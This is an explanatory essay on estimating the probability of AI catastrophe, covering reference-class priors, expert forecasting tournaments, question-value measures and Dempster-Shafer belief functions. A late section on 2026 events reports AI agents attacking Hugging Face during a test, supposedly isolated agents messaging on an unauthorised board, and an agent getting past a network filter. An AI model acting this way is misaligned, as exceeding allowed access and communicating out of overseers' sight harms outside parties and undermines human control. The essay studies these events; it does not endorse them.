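Evidence that makes extinction very likely from the top of the range leaves it at 1 in 400 from the bottom.

Critics of reference classes call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side responds with the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks comparing classes is still informative, because some are more plausible than others and people can see which ones they need to reach a high or low prior. He says anyone who wants a high prior has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

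Even within that comparison, one fact can produce very different priors. About half of megafauna species, such as mammoths, went extinct after humans arrived. If the reference class is humans alone, the prior is 50%. Freitas-Groff also divides this figure by eight, the number of living great ape species, since he knows of no extinctions that the other great apes caused, or by about 450, the number of primate species.

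| The newly intelligent species belongs to | Prior | Posterior after evidence of 25:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 96% |
| Great apes | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| Primates | 0.11% | 2.7% |

Much of the argument is about whether a superintelligence would resemble humans more closely than it would resemble gorillas or lemurs, so the choice of reference class can't be neutral. The choice of victims also matters, because megafauna suffered unusually badly, while the projected loss for mammals in general over the next century is 16%.

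The figures for earlier inventions depend on a different choice, which is how finely to count the inventions. Since none has caused human extinction, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that starts from a prior average of 50% and lowers it with each harmless case. After n cases, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Someone who counts seven broad categories of threatening invention gets 6.25%, and someone who divides the same history into 81 separate inventions gets 0.6%. These are close to the two ends of his range for this class.

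A person who can't choose between reference classes can put weights on them. Suppose someone thinks 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 are equally likely to be the right prior. The average is 8.3%, and evidence favouring catastrophe by 25:1 raises it to 69%. Updating each prior separately and then averaging the results with the original weights gives 42%, which is too low because the weights should change too. The evidence is more probable under the higher prior, so the reference class that gave that prior should now get 83% of the weight.

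Freitas-Groff calls his work rough, and at least one of his averages must be wrong. He gives 30.5% as the weighted mean of several estimates of AI's future share of the economy, but the lowest of those estimates is 34.3%. The error affects his estimates of takeover, not extinction. His takeover range is the share of resources he expects AI to end up controlling, between 5% and 60% of what people would otherwise have. He places the chance of an existential catastrophe between his ranges for extinction and takeover. But an expected share of resources is not the probability of an event, so a reader can't use 60% as a prior for catastrophe in Bayes' rule.

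### Starting at 50%

Some people would skip reference classes and start at 50%, because they have no evidence either way. The principle of indifference supports this, since it assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The starting probability then depends entirely on how the possible outcomes are divided up.

| Possibilities treated equally | Prior for catastrophe | Posterior after evidence of 25:1 |
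|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 50% | 96% |
| Extinction, permanent disempowerment, or neither | 67% | 98% |
| No superintelligence; an aligned one; a misaligned one that people stop; a misaligned one that causes catastrophe | 25% | 89% |
| The blogger's five ways to avoid disaster, or catastrophe | 17% | 83% |
| Success or failure at each of his five stages | 3% | 45% |

Deadlines cause the same problem. Someone who assigns a 50% probability to a catastrophe by 2050 and the same probability to one by 2100, because they lack evidence about either, implies that there is no risk between those dates.

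Bentham's Bulldog argues that the future is hard to predict, which counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Harms quotes this against him, since his own estimate of 2.6% is fairly extreme. But unpredictability only weakens the evidence, which leaves people closer to their prior. Doubts about the arguments that AI will be safe should raise a 2.6% estimate that started from a prior of 50%, while doubts about the arguments for danger should lower one that started from 0.2%.

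The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as a reason not to worry. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people who say that nobody has any idea how AI will go and conclude that it will be fine. That conclusion requires a low prior probability of catastrophe, which ignorance doesn't justify.

### Experts and unprecedented events

Expert opinion is a less arbitrary starting point. A commenter on the reply cited a 2024 survey of AI experts with a median of 5%, and said that expert forecasters were below 1%. Harms answered that 2.6% was still about a factor of two more confident than the experts that things would be fine. Applying the 25:1 ratio would raise 5% to 57% and 1% to 20%. But figures from experts who have heard the arguments presumably reflect them already, as does the market price that Zoellner used for his prior. Such figures work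 better as posteriors to compare with one's own.

Other people start with a low probability because extinction would be unprecedented. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that many people similarly find it too wild to believe that AI could transform the world this century. He suggests that they usually have a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem improbable. If a founder says their company will become the next Google, for example, listeners think of all the start-ups that didn't. That comparison sets their prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

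That burden varies enormously with the comparison used to set the prior. Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If there will be 100,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most important, he needs evidence of at least 17,600:1. But he argues that people alive now live very early in a possibly long future, during exceptionally fast growth. If the most important century is the one that launches a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation, he thinks a prior of about 1 in 1,000 is reasonable, which lowers the burden to about 180:1.

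Forecasting the arrival of AI itself takes much less evidence. Karnofsky describes a report based on an imagined person who went into isolation when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have invested and whether they have succeeded. By 2021, with no success, this person should give AGI a 13% chance by 2060. People had been trying for just 65 years, so their lack of success was only weak evidence about the next few decades. Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, and moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence of only 7:1.

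These figures show why calling something unprecedented doesn't settle its probability, though none of them is a prior for catastrophe. Someone who starts with a low probability because no technology has ever killed everyone must still say how many comparable technologies there have been, and how similar they were to a system that can act against people's wishes.

### Facts in both the prior and the evidence

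Freitas-Groff recommends starting from reference classes and then updating on the arguments by multiplying the odds. This works only if the arguments add evidence that the reference classes don't already include. A person who takes a prior of 1 in 6 from the fate of other species has already used the argument that AI would be like a new species. Suppose that argument accounts for 4:1 of the total evidence of 25:1. The remaining arguments then contribute only 6.25:1, and the posterior is 56% instead of 83%.

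Sceptics can make the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have often predicted human extinction and have always been wrong. This is a good reason for a low prior, but someone who has based their prior on past extinction threats has already counted much of that record. They shouldn't lower their estimate again because of the failed predictions.

People can easily count a conclusion's strangeness twice, first in the prior and again when judging the arguments. Suppose a reader gives extinction a prior of 1% because it sounds like science fiction, then finds an argument that would normally have a likelihood ratio of 25:1. That should raise their probability to about 20%. If they give the argument a ratio of only 5:1 because its conclusion sounds like science fiction, their probability stays below 5%. They may have other reasons to distrust the argument, such as a doubtful premise,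 but the 1% prior already accounts for the strangeness of the conclusion.

The example of the imaginary person in isolation suggests a way to avoid these errors. Before choosing a prior, someone can list the facts it may use and treat everything else as evidence. If the list contains only the history of past inventions, the behaviour of current AI systems and the arguments about their goals still count as evidence, but humanity's survival of those inventions does not, because the prior already reflects it.

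## Sceptics and worried experts who shared their evidence

Harms's two imaginary people see the same evidence and still end up far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether this happens with real people by giving sceptics and worried experts weeks or months to exchange arguments about AI risk. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

In theory, exchanging probabilities should be enough for people to reach agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who update by Bayes' rule can't disagree if they have the same prior and if their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge. Suppose two people start with a 5% probability of catastrophe. One sees evidence favouring catastrophe by 5:1 and moves to 21%, while the other sees separate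 evidence of 5:1 against it and moves to 1%. Each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's number, and both return to 5%.

The assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. If people still disagree after sharing their arguments, they may have different priors, judge the same evidence differently, or not have taken in what the other side knows.

### The persuasion tournament

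From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or other dangers such as nuclear war. Over four stages, they gave probabilities, explained them in writing, and revised both while working in teams. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of intermediate events, and good guesses about what other people would say, as Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

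Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the tournament's median forecasts for AI.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, which here means fewer than 5,000 survivors | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups mostly agreed on risks with a historical record, such as natural pandemics, and made similar forecasts of AI test results in 2030. When superforecasters assumed AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only to 1%, so the disagreement was not mainly about whether AGI would arrive.

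Neither group persuaded the other much. The institute called back a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their estimates.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, doubted that people had really considered the arguments. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype, and that he "didn't find a way to get them to look closely enough" to understand why he disagreed. The discussion was spread too thinly across 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If he is right, many participants heard that an argument existed without learning how strong it was. But he saw only a small fraction of the tournament, and people often think that those they fail to convince haven't looked closely enough.

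Alexander had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%. After reading the results he moved to 20–25%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most 2:1 against extinction. He would have deferred more to the forecasters if their arguments hadn't sounded poor in McCluskey's account.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, most of whom worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. They chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and concerned people whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They had therefore deliberately selected groups with a large gap between their views.

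The sceptics first read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, along with other material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it does not cover every case in which people permanently lose power to AI systems.

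| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The distance between the two groups' medians shrank from 8.4 to 7.7 bits, and some of that small change had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the concerned group at all.

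Small changes in belief may be normal in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other topics reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

In a survey at the end, people on each side could describe most of the other side's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned group attributed much the same points to them.

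A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right, which was Soares's objection to Carlsmith. One concerned participant had made this argument in the survey, but no others seem to have, so the sceptics may have had little chance to hear it.

### How to measure what a question is worth

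The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best few dozen. For each question, people gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe should be if the answer was no.

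A valuable question needs a reasonable chance of producing a surprise, and the surprise has to matter. The researchers measured this by how much a person should expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty:

uncertainty at probability p = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

value of a question = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

With logarithms to base ten, these formulas reproduce the figures in the report's examples. In one, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%. For her expected probability to stay at 20%, a no must lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.217 now, and would be 0.258 after a yes or 0.189 after a no, an average of 0.213. The question is therefore worth about 0.0045, or 2% of what she would gain from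 learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The best questions for the concerned group did about as well.

Sceptics have less to learn in absolute terms. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because their expected future credence must equal their current one. The table therefore gives each question's value as a share of the most that anyone could learn.

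| Question about the years to 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Value to concerned | Value to sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates? | 20% / 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% | about 0% |
| Will there be an in-principle solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 5% / 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
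| Will evaluators find that AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster give extinction from AI at least 5%? | 30% / 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 40% / 20% | 0% | 0.45% |

All these figures are medians. Many popular topics did badly, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth or write successful apps.

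Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal surprising new information. If so, the question mostly leaves the problem unsolved, because it doesn't identify that information. Someone who updated on both the information and their colleagues' reaction to it would also count the information twice. The sceptics also planned to follow their peers only partway. If the median superforecaster's probability rose to 5%, the median sceptic's would rise only to 1%.

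### Closing 5% of the gap

The answer to a question can change both sides' estimates without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also measured how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. In their ideal case, Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused an economic boom by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the boom is, so finding out whether it happened would almost end their disagreement by 2030.

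None of the real questions came close to this. The best one for narrowing the gap was about findings by ARC Evals (now called METR), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar project. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

Percentage points understate how much a yes would change the sceptics' view. Their median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10:1. The concerned group's median after a yes would be 25%, leaving the groups 24 points apart even though the ratio between their odds would have fallen to a tenth of its earlier value.

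The effects of several such questions can't simply be added up to show how much of the gap they would close, because the researchers asked about each question separately, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how people would respond to several surprises at once. Another question was whether AI systems would kill people in two separate incidents, the second deadlier than the first. If they did, the median sceptic's probability would rise to 1.3%, which implies a ratio of about 13:1. If this surprise and the one above were conditionally independent, together they would take a sceptic from 0.1% to 12%. If both mainly revealed that AI systems are more dangerous than the sceptic had thought, the sceptic might end up not far above 1.3%.

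The low scores have other possible explanations. The participants may have missed better questions, and events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the rest of the century. People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Asked about an AI system that resists shutdown, a worried person might picture one that defies a government, while a sceptic might picture a minor incident that only technically meets the definition.

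### Disagreements that reach beyond 2030

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

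The two groups disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A sceptic can therefore find the concerned group's scenario fairly plausible and still give it almost no chance of happening before 2100.

The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which allows for many survivors, the median was still 32% among the worried experts and 1% among the sceptics.

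Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. These reference classes give very different priors. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

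Readers of the summary disagreed about that last difference. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every topic or only on AI, since trusting them only on AI would look like special pleading. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer, because there is no precedent to cite. This seems right, but it doesn't make the theory more reliable. A third thought the argument's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. That would be more convincing if those records covered similar questions, but most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

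### Unfamiliar ideas and disputed forecasts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation, that many AI experts don't know the arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives of their own. Of the sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew such terms worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

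But knowledge may not cause the worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of the respondents do so for their jobs. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field had respondents read a short article, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their views hardly changed. The sceptics in the institute's study hardly changed their views either, after studying the arguments for 80 hours. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the disagreement that remains once experts have considered the risk, though it may explain why some have never considered it.

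The survey also shows that people's concern about catastrophic risks is a poor guide to how probable they think those risks are. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

Public debates show a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into premises and conclusions, then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met. They counted a disagreement as a root if settling another one wouldn't make it disappear. About a third of the 19,499 disagreements over existential risk were only consequences of others, so a simple count would have exaggerated how much the two sides dispute.

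| Type of premise | Share of premises used | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Causes and effects | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved systems could contain a dangerous one, and whether people can recover from an AI failure as they did from failures of earlier technologies.

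These results cover what people said on one podcast, which may differ from their private reasons. Human reviewers accepted 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but this check did not cover the models' judgements about who disagreed with whom. Koçak and colleagues suggest that disputes over forecasts can narrow as evidence accumulates. The institute's study makes this seem less promising for existential risk, because the most important forecasts concern what happens long after 2030.

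### The questions in 2026

Several events in 2026 bear on the 2023 questions. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also paused other work on its most capable models that involved tools. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

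| Question from 2023 | Closest event | What a yes requires |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities | July attack | A conclusion that AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test |
| A developer disables a power-seeking system | Training run stopped in September | Power-seeking behaviour, and an attempt to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million |
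| A harmful cyberattack | July attack | At least 100 deaths or injuries |
| A six-month pause | OpenAI's pause | An enforced international agreement |
| An international AI safety body | US–China talks | An organisation with a budget above $20 million that includes both countries |

None of these events alone is enough for a yes. The attack is most relevant to the question about evaluators' findings, which was also the best one for narrowing the gap. The attack is evidence that agents can coordinate and break into outside systems without permission, but the question also covers replication and avoiding shutdown.

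The question about disabling a power-seeking system is the hardest to judge. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. A concerned person might see this as instrumental convergence, because the agents broke into a company's systems in pursuit of a narrow goal. A sceptic might answer that they were trying to do well on a test and showed no interest in lasting power. Rosenberg and colleagues had described this problem of interpretation. Even if everyone agreed that the answer was yes, the two groups' estimates would still be far apart. Based on their 2023 answers, the median probability would be 30% for the concerned group and 0.2% for the sceptics, compared with 18% and 0.12% if the answer were no.

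*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the institute's newer forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Assuming that it comes before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These forecasts came from a different panel and don't measure the chance of catastrophe. The 2023 groups already agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, so an earlier date would affect their dispute mainly by leaving more of the century for something to go wrong.

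Past mistakes about AI progress don't clearly favour either side. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to test results that AI systems then achieved. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' AI forecasts less, but it favours the experts only to the extent that they had given those results a higher probability.

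## Reporting a range or no number at all

Sceptics and worried experts can exchange arguments for weeks and still disagree widely. Some critics conclude from this that people should stop reporting a single probability, or that governments should ignore such probabilities.

### Why a government might ignore the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. They don't object to researchers or companies making them. But a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must, they argue, justify the restriction to the people it disadvantages. It can't use a probability to do this unless someone can explain where the probability came from.

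One way to justify a probability is to use past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and using a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event resembles extinction from AI closely enough to support such an estimate. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. This is too strong, since comparing reference classes at least shows what someone must assume to reach a given prior. But the priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is a much wider spread than the insurer's 20%.

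A well-tested theory could also justify a probability estimate. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than asteroid physics, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control AGI.

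The remaining basis for a number is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons people gave in the 2022 persuasion tournament were ordinary speculation, such as an AI system that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, so a good track record is less reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate rare risks.

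Their example has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score. However, this assumes that the two forecast different events, so luck accounts for most of the difference in scores. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, where the two disagree, so a tester could use just those. Such a test could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare risks, but it can't be run on threats that resemble AI, because nobody can assemble a thousand of them.

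Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they say in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%, which is also the right probability to bet on.

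They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. That is a defensible rule for making laws, but showing that the estimates are too high would require looking at errors in both directions.

One reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The two positions are compatible, since someone can know that a policy makes a danger worse without knowing how great the danger was. But the claim about restrictions also depends on an argument about how future AI and governments will behave, which is hard to test.

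Another reader pointed out that a single estimate doesn't tell a government what its policies would achieve. If a forecaster says 5% because they expect governments to act, the low number is no reason for governments to do nothing. The risk if nobody intervenes is harder to define for AI than for an asteroid, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but a forecaster could give one for each policy, such as 5% with a licensing law and 8% without it, though both would be as hard to justify as the original number.

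### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends using two numbers alongside it from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. At least one and at most four of the six sides have a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

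In general, Belief in a claim is the share of the evidence that supports it. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the share that supports its negation:

Plausibility of H = 1 − Belief in not-H

Suppose 10% of the evidence supports catastrophe, 60% supports no catastrophe and 30% is uncommitted. Belief in catastrophe is then 10%, and its plausibility is 40%, which is 100% minus the 60% that supports no catastrophe. The 30-point gap between belief and plausibility is the uncommitted evidence.

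Lohn turns these shares into a probability by ignoring the uncommitted part, which gives 10/70, or 14%. A footnote compares ignorance to a prior of 50%, but splitting the uncommitted 30% evenly would give 25%. The shares alone don't determine which probability is right, because that depends on which side the missing evidence would probably support.

Reporting the shares of evidence can show differences that are lost in a single probability. Two people might both say 25%. For one, a quarter of the evidence supports catastrophe and three-quarters opposes it. For the other, 0.1% supports it, 0.3% opposes it and the rest is uncommitted. The Plausibility of catastrophe, meaning the share of evidence that doesn't oppose it, is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second. More research is much more likely to change the second person's mind.

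But it's unclear what "10% of the evidence" means when the evidence is arguments about AI. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Shafer, 2013) interprets such numbers as the reliability of a source. Its example is Fred, who reports truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. If Fred says the streets are slippery, Belief that they are slippery is 80%, and Belief that they aren't is zero because a careless remark isn't evidence either way.

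Bayes' rule also requires estimates of how likely the streets were to be slippery before Fred spoke and how often his careless remarks happen to be true. If the streets are slippery on only 1% of days and his careless remarks are right half the time, the probability that they are slippery is 8%, a tenth of the Belief. Shafer thinks Belief is more convincing when someone has no good evidence for the extra numbers. But the prior is one of the main things people disagree about when they discuss AI catastrophe, and Belief leaves it out.

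### Combining two reports with Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two sets of shares. Write C for the share supporting catastrophe, N for the share against it and I for the uncommitted share, with a number for each report. The rule multiplies the shares and discards the combinations that contradict each other:

conflict = C1 × N2 + N1 × C2

combined C = (C1 × C2 + C1 × I2 + I1 × C2) ÷ (1 − conflict)

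combined I = I1 × I2 ÷ (1 − conflict)

The combined N is the remainder. Dividing by one minus the conflict makes the shares add up to 100% again. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as uncommitted.

The rule requires independent evidence, so it has the same problem with overlap as multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose two reports both give the shares 10%, 60% and 30%.

| Treatment of the second report | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
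|---|---|---|
| It restates the first, so count it once | 10% | 40% |
| It is independent, and we use Dempster's rule | 8% | 18% |
| It is independent, and we use Yager's rule | 7% | 28% |

If the second report only repeats the first, Dempster's rule still more than halves the Plausibility. Repetition can also raise Belief. Ten arguments that each give catastrophe 10% Belief, with the rest uncommitted, combine to 65% if they are independent, but the result should still be 10% if they all restate one argument.

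Shafer shows that a connection between two sources can matter even when neither repeats the other. In his example, Fred says the streets are slippery, but a thermometer with a 99% chance of working indicates that it was too warm for ice to form. If the two sources are independent, Dempster's rule gives a 4% Belief that the streets are slippery. If Fred instead has a 90% chance of being careless whenever the thermometer is broken, that Belief falls to 0.5%, even though each source is as reliable as before.

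Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, says critics often complain that it is hard to know when evidence is independent, or even what independence means here. Dempster's rule combines two 25% probabilities of heads into 10%. *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (2013) also raises the concern that combining identical distributions changes them. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule altogether, partly because when two sources agree on how biased a coin is, the rule gives a larger bias than either source reported.

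Dempster's rule also has an implicit prior. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts give catastrophe 15% and 20%, leaving no probability uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines these into 4.2%. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same number, but this is true only if both experts started from 50% and then found evidence against catastrophe. If they started from 5% and separate evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability should be 46%.

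For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works like an average and leaves two identical reports unchanged. He admits that the various rules can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to check as probabilities. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of the rules, is for policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

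### Two worldviews and the same history

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not find one probability for an unprecedented catastrophe that all reasonable people would have to accept. The essay calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, it stays roughly the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting Earth is canonical because observations of orbits lead every reasonable framework to roughly the same number.

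The essay's AI example uses two imagined frameworks, loosely based on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and Yudkowsky has mocked that reasoning with a story about people who welcome an asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. The essay treats each framework as a programming language, and a theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it in that language.

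This can produce very large disagreements. Suppose one group of theories gives catastrophe a 90% chance and another gives it 1%. If the first group is ten bits shorter than the second in the pessimist's language and ten bits longer in the optimist's, the pessimist ends up at 89.9% and the optimist at 1.1%. These lengths are invented, not measured from anyone's actual theories, so the essay shows how such a gap could arise but not how large it is.

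Evidence would normally narrow the gap, but the essay claims that another year without a catastrophe fits both the optimistic and the pessimistic theories, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1:1 and the estimates still depend mostly on the priors. It also claims that a single event can move the two sides' estimates in opposite directions. If a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software, a pessimist may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, while an optimist may see a warning that will make governments act in time.

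A separate argument in the essay is that if catastrophe means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite simulation can confirm it, because humanity might always recover later. Any program that has to stop and give an answer will therefore misclassify some futures. This is a problem for that definition, but the misclassified futures may be very improbable. The problem also doesn't affect questions with a fixed test, such as whether fewer than 5,000 people will be alive in 2100.

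### When the models predict different things

The claim about safe years is true only if the pessimistic theory gave them almost as high a probability as the optimistic one did. The table compares three pessimistic theories with an optimistic theory that predicts no catastrophe.

| Pessimistic theory | Ratio in favour of optimism after 10 safe years | After 50 safe years |
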